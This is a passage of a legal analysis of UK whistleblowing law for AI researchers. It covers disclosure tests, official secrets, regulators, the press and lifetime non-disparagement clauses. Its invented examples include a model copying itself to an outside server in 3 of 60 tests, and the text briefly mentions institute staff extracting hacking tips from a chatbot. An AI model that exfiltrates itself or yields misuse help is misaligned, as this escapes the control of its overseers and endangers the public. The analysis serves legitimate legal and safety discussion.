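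The tribunal in *Hall* repeated the rule. On that rule alone, a researcher's claim would fail if they had reported only that Google ignored its framework. But California now requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so the same report may disclose a breach of Californian law. Much would depend on the framework's wording. Skipping a test before release is probably a breach if the framework says that Google "will" complete it, but probably not if it says that Google "may consider" it.

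The researcher should have the legal duty in mind when she speaks. Kilraine also lost her claim over a second complaint, about a manager who had not supported her when she reported a child-safety concern, because she had not shown that she was thinking of any relevant legal duty when she complained. Her lawyers' later suggestions could not make up for this. According to *Hall*, the worker need not describe the duty precisely or in legal language, and sometimes the duty is obvious from the context. Saying "We skipped the test in our framework, and I think California requires us to follow it" should be enough.

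Lewis and Bowers think the courts are inconsistent here. Under *Chesterton*, a worker who believes she is acting in the public interest can justify that belief with reasons she only thought of later. Lewis and Bowers see no good reason to treat legal obligations differently, provided she believed at the time that the conduct was unlawful and not merely wrong. The Court of Appeal did not consider this argument in *Kilraine*, so it remains open.

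*Kraus* still matters for breaches that haven't happened yet. Under its reading of "likely", "we might miss the reporting deadline" is too weak, while "management has decided not to report the incident" should pass. Past and present breaches do not have to be "likely", but the worker must reasonably believe that her information tends to show them.

### Official secrets and military work

Under section 43B(3), a disclosure does not qualify for protection if the worker commits an offence by making it, even if it reveals evidence of a serious danger.

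The Official Secrets Act 1989 is the main obstacle for staff on British defence projects. It applies to government contractors, including employees of companies that supply goods or services to the armed forces. A contractor commits an offence if she discloses certain defence information without lawful authority and the disclosure is damaging, for example by making the forces less able to do their job. The House of Lords confirmed in *R v Shayler* (2002), a case about a former MI5 officer, that the Act contains no general public interest defence. An engineer who gave a newspaper the error rate of a secret British targeting system would therefore risk prosecution and probably lose her employment protection.

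She might still be able to tell someone authorised to receive the information, since the 1989 Act forbids only unauthorised disclosure. In that case she commits no offence, so her report can qualify under the usual rules.

Whether the 1989 Act covers Google's agreement with the Pentagon is less clear, because the Act mainly protects British government information. It also covers some British secrets shared with foreign governments and work under international arrangements that a British minister has certified, but it doesn't cover every American secret. A London engineer who disclosed American classified information might still commit an offence under US law.

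It is unclear whether a disclosure that is an offence only under foreign law loses protection under section 43B(3). Parliament mentioned foreign law in the subsection on wrongdoing but not in the subsection on offences, which suggests that only offences under UK law remove protection. Even if that is right, keeping the protection would be little help to someone facing extradition.

The exclusion covers secrets, not everything about military AI. A researcher doesn't commit an official secrets offence merely by saying she opposes a contract that newspapers have already described.

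Other crimes can matter too, such as knowingly disclosing personal data without permission, though that offence has a public interest defence. Breaking rules to gather evidence is a separate problem. In *Bolton School v Evans*, a teacher hacked into his school's computer system to show that it was insecure. The Court of Appeal held in 2006 that the school could discipline him for the hacking, because the statute protects disclosures and not the investigations that precede them. A DeepMind engineer who gets round access controls to prove that a model's weights are easy to steal would also risk being disciplined, even if her report was accurate and useful.

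A narrower exclusion covers legally privileged information. It mainly prevents lawyers from disclosing what clients told them when seeking advice, so it matters more to Google's legal department than to its researchers.

### Contractors and people who have left

The whistleblowing provisions protect "workers", a broader group than employees that includes many agency staff and contractors who do the work personally. Workers need no minimum period of service. The provisions may not cover someone genuinely running her own business. They also may not cover an unsuccessful applicant for a job at DeepMind, because Parliament has extended protection to applicants only in a few fields such as the health service.

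Former workers keep their protection because the general definition of a worker in the ERA 1996 includes someone who "worked under" a contract that has ended. In *Onyango v Berkeley* (2013), the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that a solicitor could rely on a disclosure he had made after leaving his firm. Liguori and Kirsch could therefore make qualifying disclosures after resigning, as long as these met the other tests.

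The law also covers harm that an employer does to someone who has already left. In *Woodward v Abbey National* (2006), the Court of Appeal allowed a former employee of the bank to pursue a claim that, after she left, it refused to give her a reference because of disclosures she had made while working there. A former Google researcher could bring the same kind of claim if the company gave her a hostile reference because she had reported a dangerous model.

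### Five statements put to the tests

Suppose a DeepMind researcher makes each of the following statements to her manager, so that the choice of recipient raises no legal problem. The examples are invented.

**"We released the model on Monday although it had failed the test for helping amateurs make a pathogen."** This should qualify because the researcher has named an event and a specific result, and the result tends to show that people are in danger now. She doesn't have to prove that anybody has used the model to make a pathogen. Google's best reply would be that the failed test was a cautious early screen and that a later, more realistic test found no danger. That would defeat her claim if she knew about the later test and had no good reason to doubt it. If she didn't know, her mistake may well have been reasonable. If the model had only failed a test of politeness, the result wouldn't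 be evidence of danger, and she would need to find a breach of a legal obligation instead.

**"My team removed the failed runs from the report we sent to the regulator."** This is probably the safest of the five. If the law required Google to send accurate results, removing some of them tends to show a breach of a legal obligation and possibly a crime. Concealment is a second ground only if the missing results tended to show something on the list, such as a danger to users. Hiding a score that was merely embarrassing would not count as concealment, though it might still breach the duty to report accurately.

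The EU's AI Office has legal powers over developers. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced models, tests them by agreement with the companies, so withholding results from it may break no statutory duty. A researcher who reported the withholding could still qualify as a whistleblower if the hidden results showed a danger.

**"I think there's a 5% chance that this model will cause a catastrophe."** On its own, this would probably not count as whistleblowing, because the manager learns only a number and the researcher's state of mind. The researcher could cite *Anastasiou* to argue that an insider's estimate is information, but the claimant in that case also explained what the company would have to change to improve its chances.

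She would do much better to say, "In our tests the model copied itself to an outside server in 3 of 60 attempts, the release is set for Thursday, and I think there's a 5% chance that this ends in mass casualties". The manager now knows what happened, how often and what the company plans to do. The 5% is her assessment of how serious the danger is. She could argue that the release is likely to endanger people even though she thinks a catastrophe unlikely. That argument is good but untested, and Google would probably call the step from copying files to mass casualties speculation, so she should be ready to explain it.

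**"Google shouldn't sell AI to the Pentagon, even if the contract is lawful."** This doesn't count as whistleblowing, because the researcher is expressing a moral view and accepts that nobody broke the law. A tribunal would probably look for information about a more particular danger than the general fact that weapons endanger people. The statute does cover danger to "any individual" anywhere in the world, but if that general fact were enough, every objection to lawful defence work would qualify. Kirsch's complaint that Google cannot veto the military's use of its models has more factual content, but the lack of a veto doesn't by itself tend to show a crime or a danger.

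The answer changes if she reports that a targeting system labelled ambulances as military vehicles in one in ten tests and that an army is already using it. That is specific information about a danger to identifiable groups of people, and perhaps about breaches of the laws of war. It doesn't matter that the people are abroad. Official secrecy may then be the main difficulty, because the details that make the warning specific are also the most likely to be classified.

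Whistleblowing law doesn't give her a general right to refuse the work in either case, so the union is asking for more than section 43B provides when it demands one. Steinhorn reports that the organisers are thinking particularly of automated killing and government surveillance.

**"The race to superintelligence is reckless"** most clearly fails to qualify, because it names no event, product or decision, and "reckless" is a judgement about an entire industry. Adding that several famous scientists agree would make the opinion more respectable, but the manager would still learn nothing about what Google has done.

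The researcher may know facts that led her to this opinion. Perhaps managers cut a two-week safety review to two days so they could launch before a rival, and the reviewers never finished checking whether the model would help with cyberattacks on hospitals. If she reports that, she has disclosed information that tends to show a danger to patients, and she can add that she thinks the race is reckless.

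## Who can be told: the company, regulators, MPs or the press

Sections 43C to 43H of the Employment Rights Act 1996 set out six ways to make a protected disclosure, and the conditions get stricter as the audience widens from the employer to the public.

The invented researcher from the earlier example knows that Google released a model even though it had failed the test of whether it would help amateurs make a pathogen. Her information should qualify, so she now has to decide whom to tell and in what order.

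### The company

An employee can most easily meet the law's conditions by telling her employer, under section 43C. She needs only the reasonable beliefs that made her information qualify, and she doesn't have to try anything else first. An email to her manager is enough, but telling a friend on another team probably wouldn't count, because the friend has no authority to receive complaints on Google's behalf.

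Under the same section of the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, a worker may instead tell another person or company if she reasonably believes that the problem relates solely or mainly to their conduct or to something they are legally responsible for. If a hospital had bought the model and switched off its safeguards, she could tell the hospital. If her contract is with a British subsidiary but executives in California decided to release the model, she could go straight to the American company.

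Telling an outsider also counts as telling the employer if the worker follows a procedure her employer has authorised her to use. For example, if Google's policy invited staff to ring an independent hotline, a worker's call to it would have the same legal protection as an email to her manager.

### A lawyer

Section 43D protects a qualifying disclosure that a worker makes "in the course of obtaining legal advice". The researcher can tell a solicitor about the failed test and ask what to do. She doesn't have to believe every detail is true, so this route suits someone who is still unsure what she has seen. Her solicitor must keep the information confidential, so nobody else will be warned.

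Section 43D doesn't mention trade unions. It should cover the conversation if the researcher asks her union's solicitor whether she may report the test. If she tells a union organiser about the test to win support for the campaign at DeepMind, she isn't seeking legal advice, so she would have to meet the much stricter rules for telling the public.

### A minister

Section 43E protects disclosures to government ministers only if the worker's employer is someone a minister appointed under an Act of Parliament, or a body with at least one member appointed that way. Many NHS bodies and regulators qualify, but Google doesn't, so section 43E would not protect the researcher if she wrote to the technology secretary.

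A few ministers can hear from private-sector workers by another route, because they are on the list of prescribed persons.

### A regulator

Section 43F covers disclosures to prescribed persons, most of whom are regulators. The researcher doesn't have to tell Google first, but she must meet two conditions that don't apply when she tells her employer.

One condition is that she reasonably believes the problem falls within the subjects on which that body may receive disclosures. This protects her if she makes a sensible mistake about a listed body's remit, but not if she picks a body that isn't on the list, however sensible the choice seemed.

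The other condition is that she reasonably believes her information, and any allegation in it, to be "substantially true". To tell her manager, she needed to believe only that the information *tended to show* a danger. Before writing to a regulator, she should check what she can and claim no more than she believes. For example, she can support the allegation "The model failed this test on 3 March and Google released it on the 9th", but not "Google has given terrorists a bioweapon".

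#### No AI regulator on the list

The list is a schedule to *The Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) Order 2014* and covers more than 60 bodies and office-holders. No entry in force in April 2026 mentioned artificial intelligence. The November 2025 update of the government's plain-English guide to the list, *Whistleblowing*, had no AI entry either.

The list changed again on 2 June 2026, when the *Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) (Amendment) Order 2026* took effect. It added some bodies and changed the remits of others, according to the update notes for *Whistleblowing*. One new entry is the Security Industry Authority, which regulates security guards and door staff and announced the change in *Greater protection for whistleblowing to the SIA now in place* (2026). No AI body appears to have announced anything similar, but this is worth checking against the latest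 version of the list before relying on it.

The most surprising omission from the April 2026 list is the AI Security Institute, which many researchers would probably think of first. The institute describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The list also omits the department and the minister who runs it, although it names the secretaries of state for business, education, energy, health and transport.

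The omission makes some sense, because most prescribed persons can investigate or penalise the organisations they hear about and the institute can't. The government's founding statement, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, which uses the institute's original name, gave it the job of evaluating AI systems and supporting research. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how the institute's roughly 100 staff attack models to find weaknesses, then share the results with the companies, which try to fix them. In one recent case, they got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

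But the institute's staff would understand a failed pathogen test better than almost anyone else in government. The present list discourages the researcher from telling them, because she would have to meet the same rules as if she were telling a newspaper. If her job included sending test results to the institute, she might avoid those rules by arguing that Google had authorised the procedure. That argument would work only if Google let her use the arrangement to raise concerns, not just to deliver results it had already agreed to share.

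#### Which regulators could hear an AI warning

Several general regulators can receive warnings about AI when the problem falls within their ordinary work. The remits below are shortened from the Order, and the example warnings are invented.

| Prescribed person | Subjects it may hear about | An AI warning that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Information Commissioner | Compliance with data protection and freedom of information law | "We trained the model on patients' records without a lawful basis" |
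| Ofcom, the communications regulator | Services regulated under the Online Safety Act 2023, and broadcasting and telecoms | "Our AI search tool shows children instructions for self-harm" |
| Competition and Markets Authority | Sales and services that harm consumers' interests, and competition | "We sold subscribers a safety filter that we never built" |
| Business secretary | Company fraud and misconduct, consumer safety, and trade sanctions | "The home assistant tells people to mix bleach and ammonia" |
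| Health and Safety Executive | Dangers to workers or the public from the kinds of work it polices | "The factory robot's AI doesn't recognise people who are kneeling" |
| Local councils that enforce health and safety law | Matters that may affect the safety of workers, or of the public because of somebody's work | "Our office released a product that could injure people" |
| Health secretary | Protecting the public in England from disease and other dangers to health | "The model helps amateurs make a pathogen" |

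The Information Commissioner has the clearest remit. In 2017 the office found that the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had broken data protection law when it gave DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients to test an app. The Commissioner would be the right body for a DeepMind employee to tell about a similar transfer today, but not about a dangerous model that had been trained lawfully.

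Ofcom's remit covers only some AI products. The Online Safety Act regulates search engines and services on which users share content, and Ofcom explained in 2024 that a chatbot can fall into either group, for example if it searches the web. A model that Google is still testing internally isn't yet a service, so Ofcom would be a poor choice of regulator to warn about it.

Staff could tell the Competition and Markets Authority that Google had misled its customers about a model's safety. The authority deals with consumers' interests, so a danger to people who have never used the product fits its remit less well. The same problem applies to the business secretary, whose responsibility is for consumer safety.

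The right body to tell about the failed pathogen test is probably Camden council, not the Health and Safety Executive. The Executive can be told only about work for which it enforces health and safety law, and local councils enforce that law in most offices. DeepMind's main offices are in King's Cross, which falls under Camden. The council's remit includes anything that "may affect the health and safety of any member of the public" and arises from people's work. Read literally, that covers releasing a dangerous AI model, although probably nobody at Camden would know how to handle the report.

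A tribunal might read the council's remit more narrowly, reasoning that Parliament had in mind hazards like slippery floors and faulty boilers. But the Science Museum case shows that health and safety law already covers dangers that spread from a workplace to the public.

The health secretary is probably the best choice, because the danger is a disease and the entry covers protecting the public from disease. Under arrangements described in *Whistleblowing*, the researcher can also report directly to the UK Health Security Agency, which handles outbreaks and biological threats for the health secretary and should understand what the test means.

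She could easily miss this route if she relied on the guide, which summarises the health secretary's remit as "the provision of public health services" and leaves consumer safety out of the business secretary's remit. She or her solicitor should also read the wording of the Order, because the Order is the law.

No tribunal appears to have decided whether any of these remits covers an AI model. The researcher needs only a reasonable belief that the subject falls within the recipient's remit, so she has a good case for choosing the health secretary and a fair one for choosing Camden. Before sending anything, she should write down why she chose that recipient.

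### An MP

Any member of the House of Commons is a prescribed person, so the researcher doesn't have to go to her own MP. But the Order limits what she can tell an MP under section 43F to "any matter specified in this column", meaning the column listing every prescribed person's subjects. Her warning therefore qualifies under that section only if its subject falls within another entry.

The current government guide says workers can also blow the whistle to their MP, but it doesn't mention the limit on what they can tell one. An older version, the Department for Business, Innovation and Skills' *Blowing the whistle to a prescribed person*, did mention it. A researcher who read only the current guide could reasonably but wrongly conclude that she may tell an MP anything.

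The limit shouldn't stop her from reporting the failed pathogen test, because protecting the public from disease is a subject she can raise with an MP. She can also rely on the councils' wide remit over dangers to the public. As with a regulator, she must reasonably believe that the subject is on the list and that her allegation is substantially true.

Other AI warnings fit the listed remits badly. If she tells an MP that Google skipped a test in its published safety framework and so broke California's SB 53, the content may qualify, but no British regulator on the list enforces Californian AI law. She would need to add something within a listed remit, such as a danger that the missing test would have revealed. A warning that a targeting system mistakes ambulances for military vehicles in a foreign war would also be hard to fit under an entry about protecting the public in England.

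An MP can question ministers about a researcher's warning and repeat it in the Commons without being sued by Google, but can't order the company to withdraw a model. Members of the House of Lords have the same immunity when they speak in Parliament, but they aren't on the list of prescribed persons. If a parliamentary committee accepts the warning as formal evidence, the researcher gains some separate protection, because Parliament can treat retaliation against its witnesses as contempt.

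### A journalist or the public

A worker who wants to tell anyone else usually has to rely on section 43G. It covers a journalist, a campaign group, a professor, a friend at Anthropic and everyone who reads a post on X. The *Employment Rights Act 1996* sets four conditions, and she must meet all of them:

1. She reasonably believes that the information, and any allegation in it, is substantially true.
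2. She isn't making the disclosure for personal gain.
3. She satisfies one of three "gateway" conditions.
4. It is reasonable to make the disclosure in all the circumstances.

The truth condition is the same as for a regulator, but harder to meet in practice because newspapers like strong claims. If she tells a reporter that the model failed its test and is still on sale, she should be able to justify both statements. She risks more if she lets the reporter report her as saying that Google *knows* people will die.

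The rule on personal gain would deny protection to a researcher who sold her story or bet on a fall in Alphabet's share price before publishing it. It is less clear whether the rule covers a researcher who hopes an article will make her better known, but an unpaid interview shouldn't normally breach it. Under the Act, rewards that legislation provides for informants don't count as personal gain.

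#### The three gateways

The easiest condition to meet is having already told the employer, or a prescribed person, substantially the same thing. The researcher can do this on Tuesday by emailing her manager the test result and the release date. If she later goes to a newspaper, she can add what Google did or didn't do about the email.

The earlier report has to contain substantially the same information as the later one. Liguori's messages to colleagues about Project Nimbus wouldn't have counted as the earlier report for a story about a pathogen test. A conversation in a corridor might count, but the researcher would have trouble proving what she said. She can avoid that problem by putting the main facts in writing and keeping a record of when she sent them, without copying confidential files she has no right to take.

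Another gateway applies if she reasonably believes that Google *will* subject her to a detriment for telling the company or a prescribed person. A vague worry isn't enough, but she might point to a threat from her manager or to what happened to a colleague who raised the same problem. Google would cite its policies against retaliation. She could reply that it dismissed about 50 workers after sit-ins over Nimbus in 2024, but that would be fairly weak evidence, since Google said those workers had disrupted its offices and she would only be sending an email.

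The remaining gateway applies when she reasonably believes that Google is likely to conceal or destroy evidence if she reports the problem to it, but only if there is no prescribed person for that problem. The government's guidance, *Whistleblowing for prescribed persons*, describes the same restriction. The idea is that a worker who fears a cover-up should go to the regulator, if there is one, rather than the press.

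The lack of an AI regulator therefore makes this gateway available for more warnings. If the researcher's only complaint is that Google broke SB 53, probably nobody on the list is a suitable recipient, so a well-founded fear that managers will delete the records would let her go outside the company without telling it first. The health secretary, however, is probably a suitable recipient for a warning about the pathogen test. If so, the researcher's fear of a cover-up wouldn't open the gateway.

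She can't safely argue both that the health secretary may hear about the test and that nobody can, because strengthening the first argument weakens the second. If she tells the health secretary and a tribunal later decides that the subject was outside the remit, her reasonable belief should still protect her. But if she tells a newspaper because she thinks there is no suitable regulator, and a tribunal finds that there was one, the wording of section 43G doesn't appear to excuse the mistake.

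She would also need grounds for fearing a cover-up. In 2023 a US judge found that Google had failed to preserve employees' chat messages during a lawsuit with the games company Epic. That finding might help her if her evidence were chats, but it is weak evidence that Google would delete test logs. Since an email to her manager opens the first gateway anyway, that is the better route for most researchers unless telling Google would cause the evidence to be lost.

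#### Whether it is reasonable to go public

Even if a gateway applies, the disclosure must be reasonable in all the circumstances. A tribunal must consider in particular who received the disclosure, how serious the problem is and whether it is continuing or likely to happen in future. It must also consider whether the disclosure breaches a duty of confidentiality the *employer* owes to someone else, such as a customer.

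That last factor hardly applies to the failed test, which is mainly Google's own secret, although Google could still argue that its commercial secrecy is one of the circumstances. The factor is more likely to apply to details of the Pentagon's agreement, which Google presumably promised to keep confidential.

If she has already told Google or a regulator, the tribunal considers what they did about it, or could reasonably have been expected to do. If she told only Google, the tribunal also considers whether she followed the company's authorised procedure. If Google replies on Wednesday that it has withdrawn the model and is repeating the test, an interview on Thursday would be hard to justify. If her manager replies that launch decisions are final and the model stays on sale, she has a much better case. The Act sets no waiting period, and a few days might be long enough when anyone can already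 use a dangerous model.

She doesn't strictly have to try a regulator before the press, but if she hasn't, a tribunal may ask why. Wanting more attention than a regulator would bring is a poor reason, particularly if an official could have acted quickly. She is in a strong position if she wrote to the UK Health Security Agency first and heard nothing for two weeks.

Tribunals have protected people who went to newspapers. In *Kay v Northumbria Healthcare NHS Trust* (2001), a ward manager had complained internally about a shortage of beds for elderly patients and was told there was no money. He then wrote a satirical open letter to the prime minister, and the trust dismissed him after his local paper published it. The employment tribunal found that whistleblowing law protected the letter. Its tone didn't defeat his claim, which is encouraging for researchers who want to criticise Google harshly.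 But he had described a real problem on his own ward and had raised it with his employer first, and other tribunals don't have to follow the decision.

Whether the researcher goes to a journalist or posts on X could also matter. A specialist reporter can check the test result, ask Google to respond and leave out dangerous details. A post would also immediately reach people who want to make a pathogen. If she published the questions that got past the safeguards, Google could reasonably say she had increased the danger she was reporting. She can warn the public that the model failed without explaining how to misuse it.

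### The EU's AI Office and California's attorney general

The EU's AI Office and California's attorney general can both enforce rules against Google that have no UK equivalent, but neither was on the April 2026 list, which included only UK bodies and office-holders. Unless an amendment adds them, a London researcher who contacts either one has to satisfy section 43G or the rules for exceptionally serious failures, just as she would if she contacted a newspaper.

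She should find it easier to show that the disclosure was reasonable, though. The AI Office has had a secure online channel for whistleblowers since November 2025. If she believes the release breached Google's duty under the EU's AI Act to reduce serious risks, she could report it to the office, which can investigate in private. If she believes Google broke SB 53, she could report it to California's attorney general, who can also investigate in private.

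A DeepMind employee in London still has to meet a legal condition to be protected when she contacts the AI Office. She could email her manager on Tuesday and contact the AI Office on Friday if Google does nothing. If she contacts the AI Office on Tuesday without telling Google or a prescribed person, she has to show that she expected retaliation, or that evidence was at risk and no prescribed person could hear the complaint. An anonymous form may hide her name, but the same conditions apply.

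### Exceptionally serious failures

Only section 43H lets a worker go to the public without meeting a gateway condition. It applies if the failure is "of an exceptionally serious nature". She must still reasonably believe that her allegations are substantially true, must not act for personal gain and must show that the disclosure is reasonable in all the circumstances. Tribunals must pay particular attention to who received it, but the section doesn't list the other factors in section 43G.

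The Act doesn't define "exceptionally serious", and *Whistleblowing for prescribed persons* leaves the question to tribunals and courts in each case. There are few reported decisions, and the best known is probably *Collins v National Trust*, decided by an employment tribunal in 2006. The trust dismissed Collins after he gave a local newspaper a confidential draft report about contamination at an old waste tip on the coast where he worked. As lawyers usually summarise the case, the tribunal accepted that the danger was exceptionally serious, partly because children could get onto the site.

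If contaminated land that children might play on is serious enough for section 43H, a product that helps people make a deadly pathogen ought to be too. The pathogen could kill far more people, and withdrawing the model later won't undo what people have already learned from it. But Collins knew where the waste was, whereas Google could argue that a failed screening test shows only a remote possibility of harm. No reported decision on section 43H appears to settle how likely the harm must be.

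The researcher also risks misjudging how serious the failure is. Most of the Act's tests depend on what she reasonably believed, but section 43H requires the failure to be exceptionally serious in fact. If Google later proves that a faulty grading program caused the failed result and the model was harmless, her claim could fail under section 43H even though her alarm was reasonable. If she had told her manager first and then met the other conditions of section 43G, the same mistake would not necessarily have defeated her claim.

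When the 1998 Act was before the House of Lords, the government's spokesman, Lord Haskel, said workers with exceptionally serious concerns shouldn't hold back for fear that a tribunal would want them to wait. But he said the law shouldn't protect someone who acts wholly unreasonably, for example by going straight to the press when there was clearly a less damaging way to solve the problem.

The researcher can usually report the failed pathogen test in a less damaging way. She can email her manager in a few minutes and write to the UK Health Security Agency the same day, without waiting for a reply. Section 43H is more useful when even a short delay could be disastrous, or when telling Google would let someone hide the danger and no official will act. Even then, telling the AI Security Institute would be easier to defend than posting on X, because the institute's staff could check the result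 and contact Google at once.

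## Whether a lifetime ban on criticism can be enforced

Section 43J stops Google from using the non-disparagement clause against a protected disclosure. Google could still sue over other criticism, but it would have to rely on the common law, the rules judges have developed case by case, and the researcher could answer with the free speech provisions of the Human Rights Act 1998. No English court appears to have ruled on a contract in which a new employee accepted a lifetime ban on criticising their employer, so lawyers have to reason from cases about confidential information, libel settlements and soldiers' memoirs.

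### What section 43J leaves in force

The Court of Appeal's *Daniel Rogerson v Erhard-Jensen Ontological/Phenomenological Initiative Limited* (2025) explains how far section 43J goes. Rogerson worked in Werner Erhard's London home and had signed a confidentiality agreement with a charity registered in Singapore. After resigning in 2019, he alleged that Erhard had regularly abused staff, which the other side denies. Lady Justice Andrews said the section prevents an employer from claiming damages for a protected disclosure, as well as from forbidding it. But she agreed with the tribunal judge that a confidentiality clause isn't void for all purposes, and that an employer might still use it to protect, for example, trade secrets.

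She also said that English courts would not enforce a foreign arbitration award that treated such a clause as barring protected disclosures, even if foreign law governed the agreement. This would matter if DeepMind's contracts sent disputes to private arbitration abroad, but nobody has reported that they do. Meta used private arbitration in the United States against its former executive Sarah Wynn-Williams.

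The clause could still apply to four kinds of statement:

- **An opinion:** "Google's leaders have stopped caring about safety."
- **Criticism of policy:** "Google should not train a larger model until it can control the ones it has."
- **An ethical objection:** "It is wrong to sell AI to armies."
- **A warning sent to the wrong recipient:** the failed pathogen test, if the researcher emails it to the AI Security Institute without meeting the conditions for telling an outsider.

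The opinion, the policy criticism and the ethical objection usually aren't qualifying disclosures. The email about the pathogen test is one, but the Employment Rights Act 1996 doesn't protect it if it is sent to the institute in that way.

A single article can contain both protected and unprotected statements. If the researcher properly tells a newspaper about the failed test and also calls Google's chief executive a coward, Google could sue over the insult but not the test result. It is harder to say whether Google could sue if she called the model's release reckless. Banning that comment would require her to report a dangerous decision without seeming to disapprove of it. A court would probably treat the comment as part of the disclosure because the two are so closely connected. The tribunal's decision in *Kay* to protect an entire satirical letter supports this view, though that case concerned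 dismissal, not a contract term.

### When the public interest overrides secrecy

Judges allowed some employees to reveal their employers' secrets long before Parliament passed a whistleblowing statute. In *Initial Services v Putterill* (1967), a laundry company's sales manager resigned and gave its documents to the Daily Mail. He said laundries were secretly agreeing to keep prices up and had misled the public about why they had risen. The company sued, and the Court of Appeal refused to strike out his defence. Lord Denning said an employee may reveal misconduct that the public interest requires others to know about, but only to someone with a proper interest in receiving the information. He accepted that this could sometimes be the press.

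*Lion Laboratories v Evans* (1984) is even closer to an AI safety warning. Lion made a breath-testing machine that the police used to prosecute drivers. Two former employees gave the Daily Express internal documents that cast doubt on its accuracy, and Lion obtained an injunction. The Court of Appeal lifted it because the documents raised a serious question about whether courts were convicting innocent people. The employees didn't have to show that Lion had done anything wrong.

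The researcher who emails the failed pathogen test to the AI Security Institute could rely on *Lion Laboratories* if Google sued her for breach of confidence. Her information concerns public safety, and the institute's staff are better qualified to judge it than Daily Express readers were to judge a breath-testing machine. She would have a good defence even if the statute didn't protect the email, but it would only help her in the lawsuit and would not give her the statutory protection against dismissal.

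Both cases were about secrets, and no reported decision appears to apply the same defence to a promise not to criticise. It would be odd, though, for a judge to let the researcher publish the failed test and then make her pay damages for calling it alarming. The defence is less helpful to someone who only wants to say that the race to superintelligence is reckless, because she isn't revealing anything the public needs to know. But her remark would also harm Google less than the release of a secret would.

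### How much weight a signed agreement carries

The strongest modern precedent for Google is probably *ABC v Telegraph Media Group*, which the Court of Appeal decided in October 2018. Five employees had accused a senior executive, later named as the retail magnate Sir Philip Green, of misconduct. They settled their complaints for substantial payments and agreed to keep them confidential. When the Telegraph obtained the story, the High Court refused to stop it from publishing, but the Court of Appeal overturned that decision and blocked publication until trial.

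Bridgman Baker (2018) points out in *ABC v Telegraph Media Group* that the judges asked whether it was in the public interest to *breach the duty of confidence*, which is harder for a newspaper to show than that the story itself was in the public interest. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Philip Green and non-disclosure agreements* (2018), the court said that an express promise can strengthen a duty of confidence, particularly when people settle a dispute freely, without improper pressure and with independent legal advice. Such an agreement may well outweigh the free speech rights of the person who wants to publish.

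The settlements in *ABC* differed from DeepMind's clause in almost every way that mattered to the court. Green's accusers had lawyers, received money for their silence and kept the right to report crimes. *ABC v Telegraph*, a case summary by the barristers' chambers 5RB, records that two of the five accusers supported the injunction. A DeepMind recruit signs the clause as one of many terms of a job offer, probably without a lawyer.

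The employees who settled also knew what they were agreeing not to discuss, which makes their promise easier to defend than a promise to keep quiet about whatever the company does in the next fifty years. When Liguori joined DeepMind in May 2023, Google still had a public pledge not to use AI for weapons. She couldn't have known that Google would drop the pledge in 2025 and sign the Pentagon agreement in 2026.

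Google could reply that its researchers are clever, well paid and able to understand the contracts they sign. It could also cite *Mionis v Democratic Press* (2017), though that case too involved the settlement of an existing dispute. A newspaper had settled a libel claim by promising not to repeat certain statements. Bridgman Baker reports that the Court of Appeal said people should keep their contracts, even ones that restrict free speech, and called this an important rule of public policy. The court thought it should reopen such a settlement only for reasons that cast doubt on the parties' consent, such as fraud, undue influence or mistake.

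*ABC* is also a weaker authority than it first appears, because the injunction was meant to last only until trial and the case never reached trial. Lord Hain named Green in Parliament two days after the judgment, and in February 2019 the court allowed Green's side to withdraw its request for an injunction, according to *Arcadia Group Ltd and Others v Telegraph Media Group Ltd*. In its note on the case, *Non-disclosure agreement injunction granted by Court of Appeal*, the law firm Lewis Silkin warned employers not to conclude that every NDA is enforceable.

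### Whether the lifetime ban is void

Employers usually put non-disparagement clauses in settlement agreements, and disputes about them rarely produce a reported judgment. The closest English precedent may be *Neville v Dominion of Canada News* (1915). A newspaper that advised British investors about Canada owed money to a director of a company selling Canadian land. He accepted less than the full debt in return for the newspaper's promise not to comment on his company. The Court of Appeal refused to enforce the promise because it would have stopped the newspaper from warning its readers even about a fraud.

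A researcher could argue that the public relies on AI experts in the same way. Google would answer that advising readers was the newspaper's business, whereas DeepMind hires researchers to build AI. That distinction is fair for most staff, but less fair for someone who publishes research on the dangers of AI.

Google would probably cite *R v Attorney General for England and Wales*, which the Privy Council decided in 2003. A soldier in the SAS, a British special forces regiment, signed a contract never to publish anything about its work without permission. He had no legal advice and would have had to leave the regiment if he refused. He later wrote a memoir, and the judges upheld the contract. A lifelong promise of silence therefore isn't automatically void, and a lack of legal advice doesn't always invalidate it. But this contract protected military secrets, and the government had introduced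 it after a series of memoirs by former soldiers. Google would have to explain why its reputation deserves equally long protection.

#### Restraint of trade

A former employee could also argue that the clause is an unreasonable restraint of trade. Under this doctrine, a court won't enforce a term that restricts someone's work unless it protects a legitimate interest of the employer and goes no further than reasonably necessary. Judges have long accepted trade secrets and customer relationships as legitimate interests, but reputation is less certain. Brightmine's *Whistleblowers at work 1* lists reputation among an employer's possible reasons for keeping information confidential, but someone can criticise an employer publicly without revealing any.

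The clause doesn't stop most leavers from earning a living. A chemist who leaves DeepMind for a drug company can do her job without criticising Google. The clause is much more restrictive for a researcher who joins an organisation that tests AI models, because she may have to publish a report finding that Gemini is unsafe. It also restricts leavers who become academics or journalists, or who sell a rival model. These leavers have a good argument that the restraint of trade doctrine applies. If it does, Google would struggle to justify a ban with no end date when its own non-competes last a year at most.

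Courts judge whether a restraint is reasonable as of the day the parties signed it. Google's later decision to drop the restriction from new contracts therefore doesn't prove that it was unreasonable in older ones, though a judge might ask why Google needed it.

Even if the lifetime ban is void, the rest of the clause may survive. In *Tillman v Egon Zehnder* (2019), the Supreme Court held that a judge may delete unenforceable words if the rest still makes sense and the deletion doesn't greatly change the overall effect of the restrictions. If a contract bans criticism "during your employment and at any time afterwards", a judge could strike out the last five words. Staff would then have roughly the contract that Google now offers new hires.

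Google's own conduct could also make the restriction unenforceable. Under *General Billposting v Atkinson*, a 1909 House of Lords case, an employer that wrongfully dismisses someone generally can't enforce restrictions on what they do afterwards. A researcher whom Google sacked without the notice her contract required could use this argument. Liguori probably couldn't, since she resigned over contracts that Google had made with other people.

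#### Freedom of expression

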